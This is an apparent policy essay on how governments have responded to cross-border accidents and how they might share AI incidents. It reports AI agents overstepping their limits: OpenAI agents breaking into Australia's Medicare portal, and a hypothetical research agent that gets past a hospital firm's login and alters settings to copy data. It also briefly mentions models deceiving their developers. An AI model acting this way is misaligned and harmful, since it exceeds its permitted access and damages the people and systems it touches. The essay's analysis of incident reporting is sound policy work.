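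OpenAI sent these notices to the organisations its agents had affected, a sensible first step because those organisations can repair the damage. But a private company may have no duty to pass such a notice on, and its government may then never learn that a foreign model was involved. Even though Services Australia was part of the government, the prime minister's office did not find out for nine days. The public knows a great deal about the Medicare breach because Albanese chose to announce it and a senator asked for the emails. Most of the other recipients have drawn far less attention, so it is hard to say how governments in general have reacted to such accidents.

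### What Australia changed

Albanese set up a taskforce on the day he announced the breach. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) ran it with five other Australian bodies, including Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. The title of PM&C's *Terms of Reference* describes a review of "Australian Government arrangements" for an AI-driven cyber incident, so the review was mainly about how well the government had coped. On 29 September the government also ordered departments to review the security of their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

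The Australian government released the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them. The third, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no duty to report and set no date for one. Ministers plan to introduce an AI safety law in 2027, which may include a reporting rule.

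Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting. They had reason to, because a deadline that applied to every developer would keep an honest company from looking worse than a competitor that stayed silent. An Australian rule could also require a foreign company to inform Canberra directly, whatever its own government did. But a company would have to find the problem before it could report it, and in this case finding it took up to 54 of the 83 days.

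The review also asked for options on a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia has had one for foreign bribery since 2024. A company is guilty if someone acting for it bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. If a similar law covered AI, prosecutors would probably not have to prove that anyone at the company intended a break-in. The government seems to doubt that existing law fits an intrusion that no person planned, since it is considering such an offence.

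This part of Australia's response could discourage other companies from reporting breaches. OpenAI reported a breach that Australia had missed, and within weeks it faced a public rebuke, a possible police referral, a parliamentary hearing and talk of a new crime. The travel bans on southern Africa could similarly discourage health ministries from reporting, but the parallel is imperfect because South Africa reported Omicron promptly, while much of the anger at OpenAI was about its delay. The consequences for OpenAI had also been mild by early December, with an apology and no announced charges. Still, the published recommendations do not specify whether a company that reported quickly would be treated more leniently, and a company's lawyers would want to know that before it reported a breach.

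OpenAI's apology, dated 28 September, offered to work with Australia on how developers and governments identify, disclose and respond to such incidents. That could grow into a notification arrangement. But the arrangement would be between a government and a company, so, like the peer reviews of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, it would not count as a joint safety measure between states.

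On 1 December, Information Age listed the effects of the Medicare breach as the taskforce, the review and fresh momentum for an AI law, all domestic. Judging by that list, the breach, like the CrowdStrike outage, has so far produced neither recrimination between states nor joint safety measures. This conclusion is provisional, because barely two months had passed since the announcement, and China and Russia took just over two years to sign their agreement after the Songhua spill.

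Australia could build on its existing cooperation with its allies. In June, the month of the Medicare breach, the Five Eyes intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States warned organisations to prepare for AI-driven cyberattacks, iTnews reported in *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*. The warning came three months before the breach became public, so it was not a reaction to it.

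The ASD then warned in October that AI poses an "unprecedented" threat, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). It had issued more than 4,400 warnings in the previous year, 80% more than the year before, and it named hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea. Marles urged people to update their computers and "harden their systems", much the same advice Kwon had given Australian organisations three weeks earlier. Better defences would stop a stray agent as well as a hostile one, but a website's owner still would not know which of the two had tried to get in. That could decide whether the owner's government contacts the foreign company, its allies or the police.

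## What separates the cases that led to cooperation from those that led to blame

Of the 19 accidents and near-misses in the table below, seven led only to cooperation, three only to blame, and four to both. Four others led to neither a joint safety measure nor a quarrel between governments, and the breach of Australia's Medicare portal had led to neither by early December 2026.

Recrimination counts as strong when the government of an affected country publicly accused, threatened or penalised the state where the accident began. Complaints by newspapers, individual politicians or uninvolved countries do not count. A joint measure counts if states adopted it within about five years of the accident. The last four rows do not describe accidents, so the totals exclude them.

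| Case | Outcome | First disclosure | Cause agreed within five years? | Relations | Competent body beforehand? | Recrimination against the state | Joint measure | Used later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet naval collisions, 1967–70 | Cooperation | At once, both navies | Often not | Rivals | No | Protests | Incidents at Sea Agreement | Yes |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Cooperation | Hours, American officials | Yes | Mostly friendly | IAEA | None | Review teams, incident reports | Yes |
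| Sandoz fire, 1986 | Cooperation | Two days (waterworks), company | Yes | Friendly | Rhine commission | Company only | Rhine Action Programme | Yes |
| SARS laboratory infections, 2003–04 | Cooperation | Days, health authorities | Yes | Mostly friendly | WHO | None | Laboratory safety advice | Unclear |
| Songhua spill, 2005 | Cooperation | Ten days, Chinese officials | Yes | Partners | No | Lone politicians | Joint sampling, river agreement | Unclear |
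| Fukushima meltdowns, 2011 | Cooperation | Hours, Japan | Yes | Mostly friendly | IAEA | Mild criticism | Action plan, Vienna Declaration | In treaty reviews |
| Live anthrax at Osan, 2015 | Cooperation | Days after discovery, Pentagon | Yes | Allies | No | North Korea only | Notice of imports | Unclear |
| Korean Air Lines 007, 1983 | Both | Same day, United States | No | Rivals | ICAO | Accusations, flight bans | Controllers' link, treaty amendment | Unclear |
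| Chernobyl, 1986 | Both | 68 hours, Moscow, after a Swedish alarm | Yes | Rivals | IAEA | Accusations, food ban | Two conventions | Yes, mostly assistance |
| Baia Mare spill, 2000 | Both | 20 hours, Romania | Yes, but not the damage | Neighbours | EU, Danube warning system | Threat to sue | EU mining rules | Yes, as EU law |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | Both | Weeks, Wuhan health officials | No | Rivals | WHO | Accusations, trade curbs | Health regulations, Pandemic Agreement | Not yet |
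| Sverdlovsk leak, 1979 | Blame | Six months, émigré press | No | Rivals | No | Accusations | None in time | – |
| Hainan collision, 2001 | Blame | Same day, United States | No | Rivals | 1998 maritime talks | Accusations, crew held | None in time | – |
| Chinese balloon, 2023 | Blame | Five days, United States | No | Rivals | No | Export blacklist | None so far | – |
| Kyshtym explosion, 1957 | Neither | 19 years, exiled scientist | No | Rivals | IAEA, newly founded | None | None | – |
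| Ruthenium cloud, 2017 | Neither | Days, foreign instruments | No | Rivals | IAEA | None | None | – |
| Nyonoksa explosion, 2019 | Neither | Same day, Russia, in part | No | Rivals | IAEA | Little | None | – |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | Neither | Hours, company | Yes | Mixed | Response teams | None | None so far | – |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | Neither | 83 days (Australia), company | Yes | Allies | No | Company only | None so far | – |
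| *Trail smelter, to 1941* | Both | Visible fumes | Yes | Friendly | Joint commission | Claim, damages | Shared control scheme | Yes |
| *WannaCry, 2017* | Blame | Hours, victims | No | Rivals | Response teams | Sanctions, charges | None | – |
| *NotPetya, 2017* | Blame | Hours, victims | No | Rivals | Response teams | Sanctions, charges | None | – |
| *Fukushima water, 2023* | Both | Two years ahead, Japan | Yes | Strained | IAEA | Trade bans | Joint sampling | Yes |

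States adopted a joint measure about as often after accidents that drew strong recrimination (four of seven) as after those that did not (seven of twelve). This result depends on two borderline cases, Chernobyl and Baia Mare. The anger at Moscow was short-lived, and Hungary never carried out its threat to sue Romania. Counting both cases as mild would change the figures to two of five with strong recrimination and nine of fourteen without it, which would make blame look more harmful to cooperation.

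### Rivalry and an agreed cause

Rivalry predicts blame well. Ten of the 19 accidents involved rivals, and six of those led to strong recrimination, compared with one of the nine between other states. Rivalry is less closely linked to whether states adopt joint measures, which rivals did in four of ten cases and other states in seven of nine. Hostile governments can therefore cooperate on safety. Ding quotes Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who thought that any country acquiring nuclear weapons should get help in preventing their unauthorised use.

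Agreement on the cause seems to help even more. States adopted joint measures in eight of the ten cases where they agreed on the cause, and in three of the nine where they did not. But only one of those ten cases, Chernobyl, involved rivals, so the effect of agreement is almost impossible to separate from the effect of not being rivals. The influence probably runs both ways, since a hostile government is less likely to believe an explanation or to allow others to check it.

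States can cooperate after agreeing on a cause even if that cause is wrong. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), which Soviet and foreign experts prepared jointly, placed an emphasis on the operators that the agency's advisers later had to correct. In the three exceptions, the naval collisions, Korean Air Lines 007 and COVID-19, states cooperated without agreeing on the cause, through measures that did not depend on it.

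### Secret and forbidden programmes

In the cases of Kyshtym, Sverdlovsk, the ruthenium cloud, Nyonoksa and the balloon, a full admission would have exposed a secret or forbidden programme. None of these five led to a joint measure within five years. COVID-19 cannot be classified without knowing its origin. Of the other 13 cases, ten led to a joint measure within five years.

Secrecy distinguishes the rivals who cooperated from those who did not better than either hostility or an agreed cause does. Among the ten cases between rivals, the five secret ones produced no joint measures, while the other five produced four. Rivalry alone therefore does not explain the lack of joint measures in the secret cases, although all five involved rivals.

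The leak at Sverdlovsk and the shooting down of Korean Air Lines 007 are the best cases to compare, because they happened only four years apart and the Soviet government lied about both. In 1985 the government still agreed to the link between air traffic controllers, which did not require it to admit fault or open a military site. After the Sverdlovsk leak, the useful measure would have been inspections, which would have exposed a banned weapons programme.

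Comparing Sverdlovsk with the American anthrax shipments of 2015 is less conclusive. The United States had no treaty violation to hide, and it was dealing with an ally. Either difference could explain the calmer response to the shipments, and there is no case of an illegal programme leaking into an ally's territory that would help show which one mattered.

Secrecy explains the lack of a joint measure better than it explains blame. Sverdlovsk and the balloon caused bitter quarrels, while governments mostly kept quiet about the other three. At Sverdlovsk the Soviet Union appeared to have broken a treaty, and the balloon was visible from the ground in Montana. There were fewer grounds for blame in the nuclear accidents, which broke no clear rule and did no obvious harm abroad.

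### Institutions, shared harm and companies

Institutions affect how quickly states act more than whether they act. A competent body existed before eight of the 11 accidents that led to joint measures, but also before five of the eight that did not. The IAEA could do little about the ruthenium cloud while Russia denied being the source. It had been much more useful after Chernobyl. Hans Blix told its special session that Moscow had promised him information on 9 May, five days before Gorbachev spoke publicly about the accident. The conventions took five months, while China and Russia, which had no river commission, took just over two years to reach an agreement.

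Chernobyl and Fukushima show the limits of what an institution can achieve. The IAEA handled both accidents, and both rate 7, the top of the international scale. Chernobyl led to more accusations but also to binding treaties, whereas the friendlier response to Fukushima produced a voluntary plan and a declaration. Much of this difference comes from what the measures required. A promise to warn neighbours requires almost nothing of a government until it has an accident, but the Swiss amendment could have meant rebuilding old reactors. According to the IAEA, Grossi proposed the declaration as an alternative once it was clear that the treaty's members, 77 by Nasralla's count, would not reach consensus on the amendment.

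Harm in several countries is a poor predictor of cooperation. The CrowdStrike outage hurt companies across the world and led to no joint measures, while Three Mile Island hurt nobody abroad and led to several. Governments cooperated after Three Mile Island because they ran reactors too and could imagine the same accident at home. The naval collisions also fit this explanation, since both fleets ran the same risk. After the CrowdStrike outage, the company could repair the fault itself, so governments had little to negotiate.

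Private companies draw blame away from states. Governments strongly criticised the state after only one of the seven company accidents, Baia Mare, but after six of the 12 accidents at government facilities or involving government forces. The company accidents include Songhua, although the Chinese state owned the plant. A company can pay, apologise or replace its managers without implicating the state. Having a company to blame can also relieve governments of any pressure to act, as seems to have happened after the CrowdStrike outage. But the Rhine governments still agreed new rules after blaming Sandoz.

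### Five conditions for an agreement

The blog that credited the IAEA with the speed of the Chernobyl treaties has a broader theory of when a "warning shot" leads to an international agreement. It uses the term for an event that makes an extreme future risk seem real to politicians and the public. Its main cases are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the hole in the ozone layer and COVID-19, and it finds agreements more likely when five conditions already hold:

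- An established body has the expertise and standing to bring governments together.
- The cause is clear.
- The harm crosses borders and affects several countries directly.
- Political incentives favour cooperation.
- A technical or legal solution is ready to use.

The theory builds on the American political scientist John Kingdon's argument that policy changes when a visible problem, a workable solution and favourable politics coincide. Ozone is the clearest example. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, but the industry resisted regulation for about ten years. When scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, the UN's environment programme already had a negotiating framework and the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, and countries have since phased out 98%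 of the gases it covers. The problem also had no single culprit, because several countries had made the gases for decades.

The 19 cases most strongly support the condition about ready solutions. The IAEA's 1984 and 1985 guidelines became the 1986 drafts, and the Rhine states already had a joint monitoring programme. The cases only partly support the condition about institutions, since the two navies and the governments on the Songhua cooperated without one. A clear cause helps but is not necessary, as shown by COVID-19, which is on the blog's own list. Cross-border harm is not necessary either if voluntary programmes count as cooperation. The blog focuses mainly on formal agreements, so it treats Three Mile Island as a failure that only later provided a model.

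Favourable politics is the hardest condition to test, because it is easy to infer from the mere fact that governments signed an agreement. Relations between Washington and Moscow were terrible in autumn 1983, yet the two shared a narrow interest in keeping airliners away from Soviet fighters. The blog presents its conditions as rough and overlapping. Two more should be added. The state that had the accident must be able to take part without exposing a secret programme, and the states that would have to carry out the measure must be able to afford it.

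### When governments keep each other's secrets

A government that detects a foreign accident can also say nothing. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) studies this choice in a related field, secret nuclear weapons programmes. It argues that publicity can also weaken international rules, because a neighbour that learns of a threat may build its own weapons, and other states may conclude that violations are common and bring little disgrace. Scholars usually expect publicity to strengthen the rules by shaming violators and helping other states punish them.

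In one model, a state that wants to protect a rule discovers that a second state has broken it, while a third does not know. Publicizing the violation helps if pressure will make the violator stop, or if the third state will follow the rule regardless. The first state keeps the violation secret when the violator won't stop and the news would lead the third state to break the rule too.

The test of the model used declassified American documents on 13 nuclear programmes. The United States kept five of them secret, those of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. In July 1969 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote of Israel's weapons that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". The United States treated South Korea differently because it depended on American money and protection. American officials leaked news of its programme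 to the press and threatened to withhold loans, and in January 1976 Seoul suspended talks on buying a plant that could have produced plutonium.

All 13 cases fit the model, but there is some reason for caution, because Carnegie and Carson judged whether a violator would give in partly from the same internal papers they use to explain the American decision. They also concede that other motives could account for the silence on Pakistan. They have a good answer to the suspicion that Washington simply protected its friends, since Iraq and India were not allies. They also see long-term harm in secrecy, because if states know that the best-informed government hides some violations, its silence no longer reassures them.

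Learning of a neighbour's accident does not lead a country to copy it, as learning of a weapons programme might. Sverdlovsk is the accident closest to a weapons case, since the leak pointed to a banned programme. The United States publicised it despite having little hope of making Moscow give up the programme. That fits the model only if American officials thought that few other countries would respond by making germ weapons. They may simply have wanted to embarrass a rival that had just invaded Afghanistan.

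Publicity can also prompt the accused to destroy the evidence. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), describe how Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, and Serbian forces then returned and destroyed the graves. They propose that an international body receive secret evidence, check it and publish only its conclusions. The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal won enough trust to obtain American intelligence this way, which helped it indict the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. Nearly half of the international organisations they examined have some procedure for handling sensitive information.

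Governments that share secrets confidentially can still choose which ones to share, so they can steer an investigation towards their rivals. Confidential sharing would still have been worth trying for COVID-19, because WHO's advisory group lacked the American and German intelligence as well as the Chinese laboratory records.

### Silence after Kyshtym

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, the Soviet plutonium plant near Kyshtym. Scientists later linked the same plant to the ruthenium cloud. The tank's cooling had failed, the water had boiled away, and the remaining salts had heated up to about 350°C. About 90% of the radioactivity fell within five kilometres. The wind carried off the rest, some two million curies, or 4% of the Soviet figure for Chernobyl. Soldiers and officials moved more than 10,000 people out and demolished their villages without telling them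 why. The regional press suggested that the strange colours in the sky were polar lights.

The CIA received its first report of the Soviet nuclear accident in May 1958, after Soviet visitors to the Brussels world's fair had talked about it, according to *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*, a 1977 story by the New Zealand news agency NZPA. The public heard about it only in 1976, when Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biochemist living in exile in London, described it in New Scientist. A year later an American campaign group used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain 14 CIA documents. The agency withheld 15 more, mainly on national security grounds.

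The CIA knew that an accident had contaminated a large area, but it had not understood the cause. In an internal memo, *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (October 1978), an official called an explosion of stored waste "a scientifically incredible event", although that was what had happened. Thomas Rabl was therefore probably half right when he wrote in 2012 for the Environment & Society Portal that informants and spy planes had given the CIA a clear picture by 1960, and that the documents stayed secret to avoid damaging the young nuclear industry.

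The same memo supports Rabl on the motive, at least for that year. It advised the CIA's director not to publish an account of the accident, because Americans were intensely debating nuclear power and the agency could be drawn into the debate. No comparable document covers the years from 1958 to 1976, when protecting informants and secret flights would have been reason enough to keep quiet. The proposed account would also have misled the public, since it was meant to correct Medvedev's "exaggerated" story.

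Moscow denied the 1957 accident. When visiting American regulators showed their Soviet hosts a New York Times article about it in 1978, the hosts said they knew nothing of it, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*. *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) recounts that American scientists rejected Medvedev's account in 1979, as did a Los Alamos report in 1982, but that records that emerged after the Soviet collapse largely vindicated him. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident* reports that Moscow first admitted the explosion in June 1989 and said it had kept it secret because the plant was military.

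Both governments thus had reasons to keep quiet about Kyshtym, and neither had to negotiate with the other about it. The contrast with Sverdlovsk supports the idea that governments avoid blaming other countries for accidents in an industry they also have at home. The United States had ended its germ weapons programme in 1969, but it stored waste from its own plutonium production at Hanford, in Washington State. The silence withheld safety information that was relevant to Hanford. In January 1978 the Energy Department told a congressman that it could not conceive of a credible accident in which radioactive waste exploded, although Soviet engineers knew that this had happened at Kyshtym.

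### The limits of the count

Kyshtym became known because one scientist emigrated and a campaign group asked for documents. Similar accidents may still be secret, so the count of five cases that led to neither blame nor cooperation is a minimum. Near-misses are even easier to hide. The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 could have started a nuclear war, and it stayed secret until the 1990s. Ten more cases with neither response would cut the share of accidents that led to joint measures from 11 in 19 to 11 in 29.

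The cases are also few and connected. In seven of them, the Soviet Union or Russia was either the state where the accident began or one of the two at fault, so some of the patterns may have more to do with Moscow than with accidents. Fear from Chernobyl probably made Europeans react more strongly to the Sandoz fire. Judging two or three cases differently would change several of the percentages, but it would not erase the gap between secret programmes and the rest.

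Some of the outcomes depend on the five-year limit. With a 15-year limit, Sverdlovsk and the Hainan collision would move from blame alone to blame and cooperation, because in 1986 governments agreed to report unusual outbreaks and in 2014 the American and Chinese defence ministries adopted rules for military encounters. The balloon, the CrowdStrike outage and the Medicare breach are too recent for a final classification.

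Governments can also sign a treaty to calm their voters and then ignore it. Of the 11 accidents that led to joint measures, only the naval collisions, Chernobyl and the Sandoz fire clearly produced measures that helped in a later emergency. The measures that followed the other accidents may have prevented new ones, through better laboratory practice or safer mining ponds, but there is no record of accidents that did not happen.

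## How governments could share AI incidents

China and the United States have agreed to build an incident channel, a standing line between governments for urgent messages about an accident or a dangerous encounter. By early December 2026, neither government appeared to have published rules for using it. Officials still have to settle most of the details that determined whether older channels worked, including who answers calls.

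### What Washington and Beijing agreed

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). He kept export controls on AI chips out of the proposal. China's commerce ministry later described the exchange as the two countries' first dialogue on AI and said it took place within their regular trade talks, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, according to state broadcaster CCTV. The agreement came out at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that week.

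The U.S. and Chinese governments each describe the channel in one sentence, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese text refers to an "AI Dialogue", an exchange "in November 2026" and a channel for "AI incidents". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use it, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but the Chinese text does not. The difference is harmless unless an official argues that an accident with a less capable model was not an SI incident.

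Bessent gave a fuller account in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Either government would be able to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. He did not mention the reverse case, in which a government harmed by an incident asks whether a foreign model caused it, though the harmed government will often notice first.

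A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the public still did not know who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. It also cited Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

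The most detailed public agenda came from the Chinese side. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to CCTV, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* in early October after talking to people close to the negotiations. The article proposed that China and the United States define "major risk" and "serious loss of control", then agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly, with what information, and what the consequences for failing to report should be. China has rarely asked for such consequences in any field. The article is influential commentary rather than a negotiating position, though, and China could easily drop its proposals.

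It is doubtful that the exchange due in November took place as a separate meeting. Trump and Xi discussed AI for part of an hour-long meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had also agreed on minimum guardrails, without defining superintelligence. None of these accounts mentions a session of the dialogue or a working channel. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the exchange as scheduled for that month. The two governments may have met quietly, counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange, or missed the date. Trump and Xi expect to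 meet again in Miami in December.

Officials who negotiate tariffs also run the AI dialogue, and the trade truce they keep extending expires on 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), which also describes new friction over chips in the days before the Shenzhen meeting. If the trade talks collapsed, the AI dialogue could end too. The Soviet and American navies avoided this problem because officers whose own ships were at risk ran their reviews. China and the United States also agreed in September to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported, so an AI accident that looked like a military attack might have to go through a different office.

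### The laws that would supply the information

Governments can share only the incidents they know about, and private companies usually know first. The US government seems to have learned nothing useful about the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal before OpenAI did its own search. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could move faster than the federal government, and California already has, at least on incident reporting.

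| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State emergency office, or police or another authority in the 24-hour cases |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | A new state office |
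| EU AI Act, duty in force since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office |
| China's cybersecurity incident measures, in force since November 2025 | Operators of networks | One hour for critical infrastructure, four hours for most others | Cyberspace regulators, and police for critical infrastructure |

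The EU's deadline for reporting AI incidents is vague, but most of the big developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that makes it specific. The code gives a company two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

California's reporting threshold is so high that its law will leave out most of the near-misses that come before a catastrophe. The law counts the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control over a model as a "critical safety incident" only when someone dies or is injured. It also counts harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe more likely. The Medicare break-in injured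 nobody, so OpenAI probably would not have had to report it.

California may forward its AI incident reports to the federal government and exempts them from its public records law. The federal government is not required to send them abroad, and Congress has not passed a reporting requirement. The EU comes closest to a cross-border rule because its AI Office acts for 27 countries, but it has no duty to warn countries outside the EU.

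The Chinese rule puts the duty to report on the organisation whose network fails, whoever caused the failure, while the American and European rules put it on the developer. If an American model broke a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing could know within hours, but Washington might not know for weeks. If a Chinese model did the same to an American hospital, it is not clear that anybody would have to tell Beijing. Under the Chinese measures, a network operator that had taken reasonable precautions and reported promptly can receive a lighter penalty or none, a feature the American laws could copy.

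The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. It has 29 items, seven of them mandatory, covering things like what happened, how bad the harm was and what the AI system was doing. It also distinguishes an AI incident, which has caused harm, from an AI hazard, which plausibly could. Hazards are in effect near-misses, so the form could cover events like the Medicare break-in. But using it is voluntary, China is not an OECD member, and the form is much better suited to studying incidents afterwards than to sending urgent warnings.

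### Three designs compared

An incident-sharing regime is the set of rules and channels by which governments tell each other about accidents and near-misses. Proposals for AI fall into three designs, which could coexist. Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue modelled on the 1998 US–China maritime agreement, with regular meetings and confidential records. Elmgren and Koh focus on a bilateral channel for urgent notices. A multilateral scheme would bring in other countries through a shared database or a treaty like the 1986 nuclear convention.

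| | Standing dialogue | Notification channel | Multilateral scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Delegations from both governments | The government where the model ran, or the injured one | Every member, to a central body |
| **Trigger** | The calendar | Serious harm, or an event that the other side could mistake for an attack | A published threshold |
| **What they share** | Past cases, definitions, testing methods | Time, place, affected systems, how to stop it | A standard form, and causes later |
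| **Who sees it** | The two delegations | A few officials on each side | All members, and perhaps the public |

A dialogue can't help on the night of an accident, and either side can suspend it, as Beijing did with the maritime meetings in a dispute over Taiwan. A channel set up without prior dialogue connects people who have never agreed on what the messages mean. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments first need a habit of talking. The naval record supports them, since the American protest of 1983 worked partly because the admirals had met every year for a decade.

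A bilateral arrangement also leaves out countries that have many computers but no frontier developers. Australia, the government that has complained most publicly about an AI break-in so far, would get nothing from a line between Washington and Beijing. Yuyuan Tantian also wants more countries to have a voice. A new treaty would take years, so the quickest fix is probably the UN directory of cyber contacts. Members could agree that a stray AI model is a valid reason to use it. Replies might be slow, but the directory would still be better than a mailbox that staff check once a day.

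If governments have to choose an order, they should set up the dialogue and the channel first. Only a handful of countries host frontier developers, so two governments could cover most frontier models. Learning from the causes of incidents benefits most from having many countries take part, so it can wait for the wider scheme.

### How aviation separates learning from blame

Civil aviation has the best-developed system for learning from foreign accidents, set out in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. The sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The country where the accident happens runs the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, can each appoint a representative, who may visit the site, examine the wreckage and see the relevant documents. A preliminary report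 is due within 30 days, and a final one within a year if possible.

Prosecutors and courts can still pursue blame in this system, but in separate proceedings. Under the annex, states should keep cockpit recordings and witness statements out of those proceedings unless a competent authority decides that disclosure matters more than the harm it would do to future investigations. A pilot can therefore speak fairly freely to investigators, but has no complete guarantee that the statements will stay out of court.

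Near-misses can be shared through a separate route, non-punitive reporting, in which the rules stop a report from being used against whoever made it. In December 1974 a TWA jet descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and survived. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's. The American aviation regulator set up a reporting scheme in 1975 and found that pilots were wary of reporting to the agency that could suspend them. The following year it handed the scheme to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. The regulator waives penalties for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

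The system breaks down between states when the cause may have been deliberate, or when the investigating state is itself under suspicion:

- An EgyptAir Boeing 767 crashed off Massachusetts in 1999. American investigators attributed the crash to the relief first officer's handling of the controls. Egypt insisted on a mechanical fault.
- Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, killing 176 people, and denied it for three days. As the state where the plane fell, it then ran the investigation. Canada and Ukraine rejected its report.
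- A missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014. Ukraine handed the technical inquiry to the Netherlands, which found that the missile was a Russian-made Buk, and Russia disputed the findings. A separate criminal investigation led to convictions in a Dutch court.
- A China Eastern Boeing 737 dived into a hillside in March 2022 with 132 people on board. American investigators helped to read its recorders, as the annex entitles them to. Three years later China had still not published a final report.

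The last case is discouraging for the AI channel because it involved the same two governments, under rules both had accepted for decades. They still cooperated on the technical work within weeks of the crash, but publication failed.

Two features of aviation would transfer badly to AI. NASA can hide who made a report because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but there are perhaps a dozen frontier AI developers, so most specialists could guess whose model was involved. Aviation investigators also start by assuming that nobody meant to crash, and a government that found a foreign program in a hospital's computers would not assume it got there by accident.

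### Seventy-two hours in a hospital network

Suppose an American company is training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, to do research on the web. One of its agents, looking for drug prices, gets past the login of a firm that runs the records system for twelve hospitals in a Chinese city, and changes a setting so that it can copy a database. The records system stops working. Doctors go back to paper and ambulances take patients elsewhere, but nobody in the United States knows about it.

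| Hour | No channel | A channel that works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Chinese firm reports the failure to the authorities | The same |
| 6 | Technicians trace the intruder to rented servers in the United States | The same, and Beijing sends Washington the addresses and times and asks for an explanation |
| 18 | A security company publishes the addresses, and the press blames American hackers | Washington asks the cloud provider and the big developers to check their records |
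| 30 | Beijing accuses the United States, which denies it | The developer finds the agent and stops it |
| 48 | The developer recognises its own agent in the news, and its lawyers advise it to establish the facts first | Washington sends a first notice that lists what the agent changed |
| 72 | The story leaks, and the American denial looks like a lie | The hospitals are running again, and the governments argue about compensation |

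People on both sides may conceal information. The Chinese firm may hide that it never changed a default password. The American developer may want to finish its own inquiry first, as OpenAI did. American intelligence agencies might already know about the flaw the agent used and want to keep it secret, as the NSA did with the flaw behind WannaCry.

Misattribution is most likely between hours 6 and 18. Rented servers, a skilled intrusion and a sensitive target all look like espionage, and investigators tend to favour familiar explanations. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security publicly accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps the country's official time. An official with that case in mind would suspect a foreign intelligence agency before a malfunctioning AI research agent.

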